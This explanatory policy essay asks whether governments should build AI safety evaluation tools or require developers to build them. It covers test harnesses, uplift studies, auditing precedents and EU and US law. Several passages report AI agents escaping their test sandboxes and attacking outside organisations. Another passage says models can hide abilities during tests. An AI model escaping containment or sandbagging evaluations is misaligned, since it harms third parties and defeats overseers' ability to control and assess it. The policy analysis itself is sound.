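# Should governments build AI safety tools themselves or require firms to build them?

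## What AI safety tools are and how a government can get them made

AI safety tooling is the software, tests and written designs for measuring or reducing the dangers of an AI system. Developers, the firms that train AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write much of it for their own use. Governments began making it too in late 2023. The United Kingdom set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models and publishes testing software. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department.

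A government that wants more or better AI safety tools can build them, pay others to build them, or require AI developers to build them. Which option makes sense depends on the tool and on which part of the work the government wants to control.

### Three kinds of tool

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards can stop it from doing. To run one, a tester needs an evaluation harness, which is software that gives the model test tasks, records what it does and scores the result. AISI's Inspect is an example. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, advises testers to use a shared harness because custom code introduces errors and makes results harder for others to repeat. The same harness can run different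 tests, such as a chemistry quiz or a test of hacking skill, so a government can give the harness away and keep its test questions private.

A reference implementation is working code that a standard-setter publishes to show one correct way to meet a requirement. A good current example from outside AI is the European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint*. European Union guidelines on protecting minors online call for age checks that are robust and preserve privacy. Because such checks are hard to build, the blueprint offers specifications and open-source code for one that reveals to the website only whether the user meets the age limit. A firm can copy the code or read it to see what the regulator has in mind.

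A safety feature is a part of a product that prevents harm. In August 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced that it had built a filter that sorts conversations about nuclear matters into harmless and worrying ones. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, supplied a list of warning signs and checked how the filter classified test messages. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the filter was 96% accurate in testing. The test used about 300 invented prompts, and Anthropic had only encouraging early data on real conversations.

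A government that writes a safety feature is writing part of what the firm sells, because the feature runs inside the product for every customer. A harness or a reference implementation can stay outside the product.

### Writing, running, judging, acting

Writing a test, running it, judging the result, and acting on that result are separate jobs. A state can take on any one of them and leave the rest to others.

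*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same division to compare nine auditing regimes, most of them American. In aircraft certification, public bodies are heavily involved in developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. Public involvement tended to be greater where information was sensitive, checking was expensive, and third parties could be harmed. The researchers did not measure which arrangement works best.

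Several of these combinations already exist in AI. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, published voluntary draft guidance on how to run automated tests, which it introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST goes further in its AI Technology Evaluation programme, where, according to Defense One (2026), it supplies unseen test data, metrics and scoring, and developers can choose whether to enter.

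UK AISI writes tests, runs them and judges the results, but it is not a regulator. It also does not certify models as safe, and said in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too young for that. The European Union can do all three jobs and also regulate. According to the European Commission's tender notice *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model under the AI Act, and the Commission may then tell the provider to reduce a risk or restrict the model's availability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) favours a system like the one for company accounts, in which private auditors evaluate models and public authorities set and enforce the rules.

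Writing a test and running it are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that interpreting a result correctly can take detailed knowledge of how the test was built. Some methods also require repeated experiments with a particular model, so the person writing the test needs as much access to the model as the person who later runs the test. A government that has others write its tests will probably still need a few people able to write them.

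### The routes, and the separate matter of compulsion

The same memo, from a group convened around Oxford's AI governance researchers, sets out four routes, along with criteria for choosing between them.

A government can get an evaluation made in four ways. First, a public institute can write it itself. The institute can use classified information and is independent of the developers, but the work takes a lot of public staff time and does little to create outside suppliers. Second, the institute can write the tool jointly with contractors, which brings in specialist knowledge but requires coordination. Third, it can give others grants to do the work. This encourages experiment and lets several groups try the same problem, but gives the state less control over quality. Fourth, the developer can write the evaluation, under a voluntary promise or a legal order. Developers know their models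 best and can often do the work cheaply, but they have an obvious interest in a favourable result.

Real projects fall between these points. The nuclear filter had a government's knowledge in it and a company's code.

Whichever route a government takes to get a tool written, it still has to decide whether to require anyone to use it. Scytales of Sweden and T-Systems of Germany develop the European age-check code under a two-year Commission contract. The Commission recommends that member states use the code, and firms may use it for free. Countries can change the branding and the language, but the Commission does not let them change the privacy features. Adoption is optional, but a legislature could make the same code compulsory without changing it, so a government can both build a tool and mandate its use.

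### Kinds of mandate

A mandate is a legal duty on a firm to do, build, test or disclose something. The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* covers only binding commands, which excludes voluntary guidance such as NIST's draft. It classifies commands by whether they fix the means or the end, and by whether they address one cause of a problem or the whole problem. Three of the four kinds of mandate below fit readily into that scheme. The right-hand column is illustrative and does not describe any existing law.

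| Kind of mandate | What the firm must do | Example outside AI | What it might look like for biological misuse of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed technology | Use a named method or device | Fit a particular type of valve | Run a named test on a named harness before release |
| Performance standard | Reach a set result by any method | Keep sulphur dioxide emissions under a limit | Show that the model helps novices no more than a search engine does, within a set margin |
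| Management-based rule | Write, follow and document its own safety plan | Analyse threats and run a safety management programme | Keep a plan for finding and reducing biological misuse, and records of following it |
| Disclosure duty | Report or publish information | Publish pollution figures | Publish which tests the firm ran and what they found |

Disclosure is hard to classify. The National Academies classify it by its purpose, which may be to inform buyers or to make the firm confront a problem. They also describe a broader kind of command, the general duty to avoid harm, which takes effect mostly through penalties and liability after harm occurs.

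Each type of mandate requires something different from the state. To prescribe a technology, officials must already know what works. They don't need to know this to set a performance standard, but someone must write a test that reliably measures the result. Under a management-based rule, the firm does most of the planning, and the regulator must judge whether the plan is serious or just for show. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI combines these types. Developers who sign it choose their own evaluations, but these must be internally sound, apply to real use and be repeatable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science presents these requirements as a model for other testers.

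### One test, four ways

One AI safety question is whether a given model helps a novice with dangerous biology. Researchers call such help uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines the term, for AI safety work, as an increase in human capability that comes from access to AI. Researchers usually give one group of novices the internet and another group the internet plus the model, then compare how they do on the same harmless stand-in tasks. A wrong result may miss a real danger or lead to a model being held back when it poses none.

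One option is for the state to do everything itself. UK AISI has run its own studies of how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory plan as those with only the internet. Taxpayers fund this work, and officials control the test questions and often the results. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledged that the institute had previously shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. If a study is wrong, ministers are politically accountable, but there may be less recourse in court, because under sovereign immunity nobody can sue a state without its consent.

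A government can also hire contractors to build the tools with public money. In 2024, AISI's tender *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* sought outside help, including support for human uplift studies. The US Department of Commerce's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) set a ceiling of $3 million for several suppliers. The European Commission offered €9.08 million across six lots, one of them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. A consortium won that lot, and SecureBio (2026), the member that writes its biology tests, had already won a similar award from CAISI. The Commission wants new tools that are "private to the Commission", so the contractor and the regulator would see the questions but developers would not. The government holds the contractor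 to its contract and is itself accountable to everyone else.

The closest example of the grant route is a trial with private funders. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 beginners through up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. Among those with AI, 5.2% finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. Far fewer people finished than the researchers had planned for, and by their own estimate the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it does not rule out a moderate effect. Two funders, one of them the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, each had a seat on the advisory board and could advise on the design but not decide it. A ministry could fund work under the same arrangement, with the researchers writing and holding the questions and taking responsibility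 for mistakes. That responsibility could deter small groups, and Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public institutes might take on their liability for a few years.

The last option is for the developer to make the tool itself. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared how much the company's own model, Beam, and another firm's model, Kimi K3, helped novices. The trial covered one pathogen and involved no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant. Reflection nonetheless concluded that neither model offers novices material help. The sample was small and had a large outlier, so the trial could fail to find an effect but could not show that there was none. A mandate would require developers to do this kind of in-house testing. The developer would pay for the test, write and see the questions, and be liable for errors,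 though it might plead a compliance defence, the argument that it did what the regulator required.

Thurnherr and colleagues work through the same example and recommend that public bodies fund several outside groups, and perhaps also order developers to write tests that others can verify. They reason partly that a novice study should be fairly cheap to develop, which now looks optimistic. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot with staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that such studies can take months to plan and run. Cheap versions, like Reflection's, leave out the laboratory, which seems to matter a great deal. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) contrasts the weak result from Hong and colleagues with another study, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks. Whoever writes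 the test chooses between laboratory and computer-based tasks, and that choice may largely determine the result.

### Public goods and externalities

Two ideas from economics help explain why developers, left alone, might do too little of this.

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to restrict to those who paid. A published harness is close to a public good because every rival can copy it. The developer that pays to write it bears the whole cost but gets only a fraction of the benefit, so firms tend to build less of it than they would collectively want. Test questions fit the definition less well, since a model trained on them may score higher than its abilities justify, and one careless user can spoil them for everyone else.

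An externality is a cost that falls on outsiders who never agreed to it. If an AI model helped someone release a pathogen, most of the victims would have had no dealings with the model's developer. Stein and colleagues apply this idea to advanced AI and cite the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued a century ago that such costs call for government intervention. A firm that counts only its own losses will test its models less and fix fewer problems than the public would want.

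Public money can solve the first problem, because once the government has paid for the harness, everyone can use it. It does much less to solve the second. A developer with a free harness still has little reason to spend months on a novice trial whose result might delay its launch, unless the law requires the trial or makes the developer pay for the harm.

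## The case for governments building the tools

The main complaint from supporters of government-built tests is that AI developers judge their own products. At a 2026 hearing, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed letting developers certify themselves and wanted the national laboratories and other federal experts to lead testing, according to the committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models broke out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, a witness, agreed that testing before release is a job for the state, telling the committee that "Government has biologists, it has nuclear weapons experts."

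### Independence, secrets and know-how

A developer that writes its own test can pick easy questions or stop testing once the model passes. Even an honest developer may do this, because a bad result can delay a launch. Thurnherr and colleagues are most worried about this conflict of interest where regulators rely on the results. They also point out that a model can be trained or prompted to hide an ability during a test, which makes a reassuring result hard for outsiders to check.

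Outside testers are more independent, but they may soften their findings if they need the developer's next contract. A public institute doesn't depend on that contract. In a September 2026 letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause told Senate leaders that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". The coalition asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits, but private auditors could carry out the audits. The conflict of interest is a reason to keep developers from assessing their own systems, but it doesn't settle who should assess them instead.

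Governments have a stronger case for building tools that require classified data. For example, writing a test of whether a model could help design an advanced biological weapon may require classified data on engineered pathogens. Some private staff hold security clearances, but Thurnherr and colleagues think large-scale work on classified material is difficult in the private sector and, for some of the most sensitive material, impossible. They also caution against applying this argument too broadly, since much biological testing, such as measuring how well a model troubleshoots a laboratory method, needs no clearance.

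Government-built tools could also make models easier to compare. If each developer uses its own test, outsiders can't easily tell which model is more dangerous. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, says AI has "no common measuring stick", whereas nuclear facilities are sorted into hazard categories with set safeguards for each. Under the proposal, NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish hazard levels for AI within six months. A scale alone would not make results comparable, since two developers could still measure the same danger in different ways. The proposal would also put federal examiners inside the companies, with full access to models and facilities.

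The last reason is that officials can learn from continued access to firms' information. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies in aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and several other fields used what they learned this way to write more standardised guidance, and over time private auditors could take over some of the work. The firms that know most do not always share what they know. Stein and colleagues cite as examples oil companies' research on climate change and the information that auditors withheld in the Enron accounting scandal.

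This is evidence that officials learn something from access. It is reasonable to infer that they learn more from writing tests, since people who have built a test tend to know where it fails. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues that independent organisations rather than the government should do the testing, because the US government lacks the talent. But Leicht concedes that someone must oversee those organisations, and that government will need some capacity of its own to do so.

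### What duplication costs

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose five developers each need the same evaluation harness. Each would pay $4 million to build its own and $1 million a year to maintain it. A government version must work with all five developers' models, so assume it costs twice as much to build and maintain as a single developer's version, and that each developer spends another $1 million connecting its models to it.

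| Cost over five years | Five private harnesses | One government harness |
|---|---|---|
| Building | $20 million | $8 million |
| Upkeep | $25 million | $10 million |
| Connecting models | None | $5 million |
| Total | $45 million | $23 million |

The shared harness saves $22 million, and it may get built where private ones would not. If a harness is worth $7 million to each of the five developers over the five years, none of them will spend $9 million to build one. But it is worth $35 million to them together, which is more than the $23 million the shared version costs.

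The saving depends on developers using the government harness. If one developer adopts it and the other four build their own, the total cost is $55 million, $10 million more than if the government had done nothing. At least three of the five must adopt it for the programme to pay for itself. This part of the case therefore depends on whether enough developers use tools such as UK AISI's Inspect.

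The cost calculation doesn't depend on civil servants writing the code, either. A contractor or an industry consortium might build the same harness for the same price, but the government can pay for it without first getting five rivals to agree on how to split the bill. The calculation also applies much better to harnesses than to test questions, because sharing test questions can spoil them.

### Sorting tests by who should write them

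These reasons apply to some tests far more than to others, so a government needs a way to sort the tests. Thurnherr and colleagues proposed criteria for this in their January 2025 memo. Each criterion concerns either the risk a test addresses or the method it uses.

| Criterion | What it asks | How it affects the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk: expertise | How rare is the subject knowledge? | Favours whoever has it, though public and private bodies can both build it up over time |
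| Risk: sensitivity | Does the work need classified information? | Favours government |
| Risk: urgency | Could harm come soon, with no good test available? | Favours the fastest builder |
| Risk: incentives | Who most wants to prevent this harm? | Favours government if developers and outside testers both have competing interests |
| Method: model access | Must the test writer see or alter the model's inner workings? | Favours the developer, or a body that the developer lets in |
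| Method: cost | How much data, expertise and computing does it take? | Favours builders with enough money |
| Method: technical skill | Does it need experience with particular testing techniques? | Favours builders who have that experience |
| Method: verifiability | Could a public body tell whether the finished test works? | If so, others can safely write it |

People who want to misuse a model that anyone can download can retrain it, so test writers need to be able to retrain it too. Thurnherr and colleagues add that a closed model's files might leak, so testing such a model as if it were open may sometimes be wise.

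To do the sorting, officials first ask who has the skills, clearances, access and money to write the test. They then judge which of these candidates is suitable by asking who would produce a working test fastest and whether that candidate is independent enough for a risk of this size. If not, officials should ask whether a public body would notice if the test didn't work, and how soon.

The memo applies this to three cases:

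- **Detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons.** The testers attack the model with near-complete access to its internals. The work may need classified information, rare skills and deep access, so public institutes should write these tests in-house.
- **Help for novices from unclassified biology.** This is the uplift study, for which the memo favours grants to outside groups and perhaps a mandate.
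- **Misuse for cyberattacks.** The testers attack the model from outside, as a user would. Expertise exists both inside and outside government, much of the information is unclassified, and the tests don't need deep access. The recommendation is the same as for the uplift study.

Thurnherr and colleagues want public bodies eventually to concentrate on overseeing a private market, partly because budget cuts could turn a public institute into a single point of failure. They would leave government only the most sensitive tests, those that require deep access, and they suggest that institutes in countries with frontier developers might run these for other countries' institutes too.

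The answer for cyberattacks may already have changed. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that a presidential order in June told the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. If good cyber tests now draw on secret information, the memo's criteria support having government build at least some of them. The memo predicts shifts of this kind and advises public bodies to keep reviewing the criteria.

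### Evidence from nine other industries

*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares how auditing regimes in other industries divide this work. It covers civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities and large online platforms, as well as cybersecurity for nuclear plants, government contractors and the bulk power grid. All the regimes are American except the one for online platforms, which is European.

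One paper rated each industry it studied on the severity and uncertainty of its risks, the cost of checking firms' claims, the sensitivity of the information, and the concentration of the market. Some of the measures are crude, such as using the number of Google News results to measure public concern and salaries to measure how rare a skill is. In nuclear cybersecurity, where an accident could be catastrophic and much of the information is restricted, public bodies judge the evidence and help to collect it. Private auditors check radio devices, which are numerous and relatively harmless.

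Stein and colleagues used these cases to develop a three-step procedure for choosing an auditor. The first step is to decide whether an audit is critical, which means that the risks are not well understood or the test is not standardised. A critical audit calls for a public body or an auditor it appoints. The second step is to ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. Private firms suit a large volume of audits if they can work without sensitive information. The third step is to match the auditor to those needs.

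For advanced AI, the procedure gives public bodies a direct role in tests that concern critical risks such as threats to national security, require access to a model's internals and involve sensitive information. Under public supervision, private auditors could check companies' governance and security and run standard question-and-answer tests. Thurnherr and colleagues reached a similar division, as expected given that they adapted the earlier framework and the two groups share several members.

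This study offers less support for government-built tools than its conclusions suggest. Its procedure mainly determines who should collect and judge evidence. Stein and colleagues expect that all types of auditor will probably help write the tests, as they already do in nuclear cybersecurity. The comparison therefore supports having the state run sensitive tests and help write them, but not giving it a monopoly on writing them. With nine cases and no measure of effectiveness, the study can't show that public involvement makes anyone safer.

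Stein and colleagues also estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union may need hundreds of public staff for AI auditing if risks and market concentration stay high. They scaled the staffing of comparable American regulators to the size of the US generative AI industry, then worth about $25 billion. They call the result a rough first approximation and note that an industry's size does not necessarily reflect its demand for audits.

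Their other estimate, that a single threat could occupy up to a dozen people, makes the figure more plausible. At that upper limit, four threats would occupy nearly 50 people for one model, and several developers may release models in the same month. Many of these people would have to be specialists. At the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses complex medical products directly, more than 70% of auditing staff are technical. It is unclear whether governments can hire such people.

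### What US proposals would have government write

In October 2026 Cantwell set out a fuller plan, described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). NIST would write measurable safety standards covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and agents that escape their test environments. Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards.

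Under Senator Maria Cantwell's plan, government and outside groups would share the continuous testing. A committee aide quoted in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) said that tests for biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while outside testers might be better placed to check whether agents deceive their operators. The Oxford memo divides the work in much the same way. Cantwell's plan has no legislative text yet, and the aide left the penalties to later negotiation.

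The American AI Security Act, introduced in September 2026 by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, takes a narrower approach. As Mills describes it, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) full access to powerful models before release, and the agency would evaluate whether the models could assist cyberattacks or the development of chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The NSA, not the firm, would have to supply the tests, whether it wrote them or got them from someone else.

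In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), ARI proposes a larger public role, in which government does the primary checking itself and accredits private verifiers to work under its supervision. OpenAI, one of the companies that would be checked, also wants federal institutions that can evaluate frontier systems. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes making CAISI the main federal institution for frontier AI safety.

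| Proposal | What government would write or do | What it would require of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Cantwell framework | Write standards and do some of the testing | Pass an independent audit, disclose risks and report incidents |
| American AI Security Act | Evaluate models through the NSA | Give full access before release |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Write hazard levels and required safeguards, and station examiners inside companies | Open models and facilities to examiners |
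| ARI's blueprint | Do the primary checking and supervise private verifiers | Publish safety plans and file regular disclosures |

In all four, government would set the standard, do the checking or both. A regulator could carry out any of them with tests it had bought, without writing evaluation software itself. This is also true of the newest bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three from Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to establish an evaluation regime, with power to block dangerous models. Politicians who want the state to lead on testing have mostly asked for authority and access, and have said much less about who should write the tests.

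### Crowding out and who pays

A government that gives its tests away may do some harm. Private testers can't easily sell what the state offers for free, so fewer people will start companies that do testing, and the state may end up as the only supplier. Developers also save money, and if their products create the risk, it seems odd for taxpayers to pay for measuring it.

The severity of the crowding out depends on the tool. A free harness helps small testing firms because they can spend their money on writing good tests instead of rebuilding the same software. Thurnherr and colleagues list tools like Inspect among the ways to encourage a private market. A complete government test with an official verdict competes more directly with these firms, because a developer that has passed it has little reason to pay for another opinion.

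Government tools would also have little private market to crowd out yet. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* starts from the position that there is no independent private market for checking AI developers. Leicht, who would like one, thinks only one organisation, the American evaluator METR, is close to being able to do the whole job. Free government tests could still stop a market from forming, but a government can separately create demand for private testers. For example, Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

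The objection about cost has a simpler answer, because governments can build the tools while companies pay for them. Thurnherr and colleagues agree that AI companies should pay most of the cost of evaluation, since they gain most from advanced AI, but see a danger in letting them do the evaluation as well. They don't work out how to charge companies, but a levy on developers would fit their reasoning.

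In the invented example, the government spends $18 million over five years, or $3.6 million a year. A levy split equally among five developers would cover this at $720,000 each per year. Connecting its models to the harness brings each developer's total to $920,000 a year, compared with $1.8 million a year for a private harness. Taxpayers pay nothing, and every developer that would have built its own harness saves money. An equal split would be hard on a small firm, so a legislature might prefer to scale the levy by revenue.

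The levy would have to be compulsory, or each developer would wait for the others to pay. A fee for each use of the software would work badly, since one more user costs the government almost nothing and the fee would drive some users away. But when a public team spends weeks testing one model, the government can reasonably charge that developer for the staff time.

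## The case for requiring developers to build them

A mandate requires developers to build safety tools as well as pay for them, whereas a levy makes them fund tools that the state builds. The case for a mandate is that the developer knows the model, can change it and should answer for it when something goes wrong.

### What the developer knows and can change

Developers already know things that an outside tester has to discover, such as what went into the training data and which requests slipped past earlier filters. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) makes the same argument about food plants and chemical works, where firms know their own staff and equipment well enough to foresee risks that an inspector would miss and are better placed to adapt when conditions change.

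Only the developer can build safety into a model during training. An outside test can show that a model gives useful advice on growing a pathogen, but the developer has to remove the relevant training data, teach the model to refuse or add a filter. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risk of misuse depends on the safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. A developer that tests throughout training can act on a bad result at once, whereas a government institute often sees a model only when it is nearly finished.

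A mandate also gives developers a financial reason to build safer models. A developer that must do the testing and repairs itself pays more if its model is more dangerous, whereas under a levy based on revenue it pays the same amount however dangerous the model is.

Responsibility is also clearer when companies build their own tools. If a company's filter fails, the company can't blame a ministry for writing it, although it may still argue in court that it complied with the law.

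Finally, a rule that specifies results lets developers adopt better methods. If a legislature had written a particular chemistry quiz into law in 2023, developers would still have to run it today, even if every new model got full marks.

### Which mandate suits which problem

Coglianese and Lazer sort mandates by two conditions. If the government can measure the harm cheaply, it can set a performance standard and let firms find the least costly way to meet it. If firms resemble one another and their technology is stable, the government can prescribe a method. If neither condition holds, a management-based rule may be the best option left, because it uses what the firm knows and the regulator doesn't.

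Frontier AI mostly falls into the last group. The technology changes too quickly for a prescribed method to stay suitable for long, though one might otherwise make sense because there are few frontier developers and their models are broadly similar. The harm is also hard to measure, as the laboratory trial with beginners showed.

A law can combine these types of rule. American meat plants write their own plans for controlling hazards, but they must also meet government limits on salmonella and *E. coli*. An AI law could let developers write their own plans for most risks while setting a fixed target for something measurable, such as the share of known dangerous requests that a filter must block.

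### The catalytic converter

The strongest precedent for ordering firms to build something is the US limit on car exhaust. It was a technology-forcing standard, which the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) defines as a limit that firms must meet by a set date with technology that works in trials but is not yet in wide commercial use.

Regulators in Los Angeles had taken a weaker approach in the 1950s. When a county supervisor wanted to require emission controls on new cars, the county's lawyers advised that any such rule would be void until a satisfactory device was on the market. That gave carmakers little reason to sell one. The engineer Eugene Houdry had invented a rudimentary catalytic converter by the late 1950s. According to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*, the government accused carmakers of conspiring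 for years to keep such technology off the market, and the antitrust case ended in a settlement.

In 1970 Congress reversed the approach. The Clean Air Act required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides by 1975, and let carmakers choose the method. Nobody was sure how they would do it, and the government later postponed the deadline. But about four in five new cars had catalysts in the 1975 model year, up from none in 1974. Those early catalysts controlled two of the pollutants, and a version that controlled all three arrived in 1981.

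Carmakers built the catalysts, but the government had to require unleaded fuel because leaded petrol made them less efficient. The government also decided how to test them. Manufacturers run a federal test procedure and submit the data, and regulators approve the car for sale. Regulators later test cars already on the road and can order a recall at the manufacturer's expense.

AI regulators could copy this where they have a good measure and a working prototype. Filters against dangerous biology requests come closest, since several developers already run them. Demanding proof that a highly capable model will never act against its operators would be much harder, because no developer has a prototype of such a proof. The National Academies cite California's 1990 zero-emission vehicle rule as an example of overreach, because the state had to scale it back when carmakers could not comply at a reasonable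 price.

### Making firms plan, and making them act

Most AI dangers cannot be measured the way a car's exhaust can, so lawmakers have turned to management-based rules. Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model to show how these rules can backfire.

Suppose a firm thinks there is a 10% chance that a safety review will reveal a way to save $1 million. The review's expected value is $100,000, so the firm will do it if it costs less than that. Now suppose the regulator can force the firm to act on whatever it finds, and there is also a 10% chance that the review reveals a fix that costs the firm $2 million and benefits only the public. The expected value becomes $100,000 minus $200,000, an expected loss of $100,000 before the cost of the review itself, so the firm is better off not doing the review.

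A law that required developers to fix every danger they found, but not to look for dangers, would reward those that tested least. If developers have no incentive to do either, which Coglianese and Lazer think is probably the most common case, the law has to require both, and the regulator has to be able to check both.

Sometimes requiring firms to plan is enough to get them to act. Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to carry out the plan. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, presumably because many of them saved money. AI developers have a similar incentive to do some kinds of testing, since customers don't want a model that leaks their data, but not to run a biology test whose main effect may be to delay a launch.

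The early record of American food safety rules, which require firms both to plan and to act, is discouraging. The Food and Drug Administration inspected fish processors once a year. In about half of those visits, the product line the agency had chosen to inspect wasn't running, so inspectors could only read the paperwork. After three years, most processors' plans still broke the rules. Meat plants had government inspectors on site all the time, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good.

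A frontier AI law covers a handful of companies, while the US rule on chemical accidents covers more than 25,000 facilities, so an AI regulator would have far fewer plans to read. But it would still need staff who can judge whether a plan is good.

### The law in December 2026

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must evaluate their models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

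The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers that sign it write a safety framework, send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, and bring in independent evaluators unless an exception applies. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these models since August 2, 2026. If it suspects a breach, it can investigate and impose a fine of up to 3% of annual sales, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

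California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to publish a report with each new model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the expertise, and that it gives public bodies powers to verify their claims.

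In late 2025, New York passed a similar law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois followed in mid-2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws as nearly identical, except that Illinois also requires an independent audit.

| Rule | Must the firm test? | Must it publish a plan? | Must it report incidents? | Must it admit outsiders? | Who writes the tests? |
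|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | No, but it must keep documents for the AI Office | Yes, to the AI Office | Yes, if the Commission decides to evaluate the model | The developer, though the Commission can use its own |
| EU code of practice | Yes | It sends the plan to the AI Office and publishes a summary where needed | Yes, within set deadlines | Usually, as independent evaluators | The developer and its evaluators |
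| California | It must assess catastrophic risks in the way its plan describes | Yes | Yes, generally within 15 days | No, but it must disclose any use of outside evaluators | The developer |
| New York | Much as in California | Yes | Yes, within 72 hours | No | The developer |
| Illinois | Much as in California | Yes | Yes | Yes, as independent auditors | The developer |

None of these laws requires developers to run a government-written test, and the tests the Commission is buying are for its own use. California's law also sets no minimum standard for tests, so a developer with weak tests could probably comply by describing them accurately and following its plan.

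Supporters see this as a sensible start. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi describes the California law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and expects the state to need better ways to evaluate models.

### The agents that left their test environments

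The EU's rules may soon get their first real test. In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped the environments meant to contain them. OpenAI's attacked Hugging Face, as described earlier, and Anthropic's gained access to three outside organisations.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models, but she did not name the companies. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

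Any case would involve a dispute over the Act's scope. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that it therefore does not cover either incident. But Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The text of the Act supports arguments on both sides. It requires developers to assess systemic risks that may arise from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, which would be odd if the law did not cover development at all. The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". But both companies meant their tests to stay in a closed environment, so the Commission would have to argue that an escape turns a closed test into a real-world one.

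If the lawyers are right, the mandate has a serious gap, because the sandbox is itself a safety tool and matters most before release, when the developer knows least about what a model can do. California's law does cover activity inside the company to some extent, since large developers must send summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models to the state.

### Proposals in Congress

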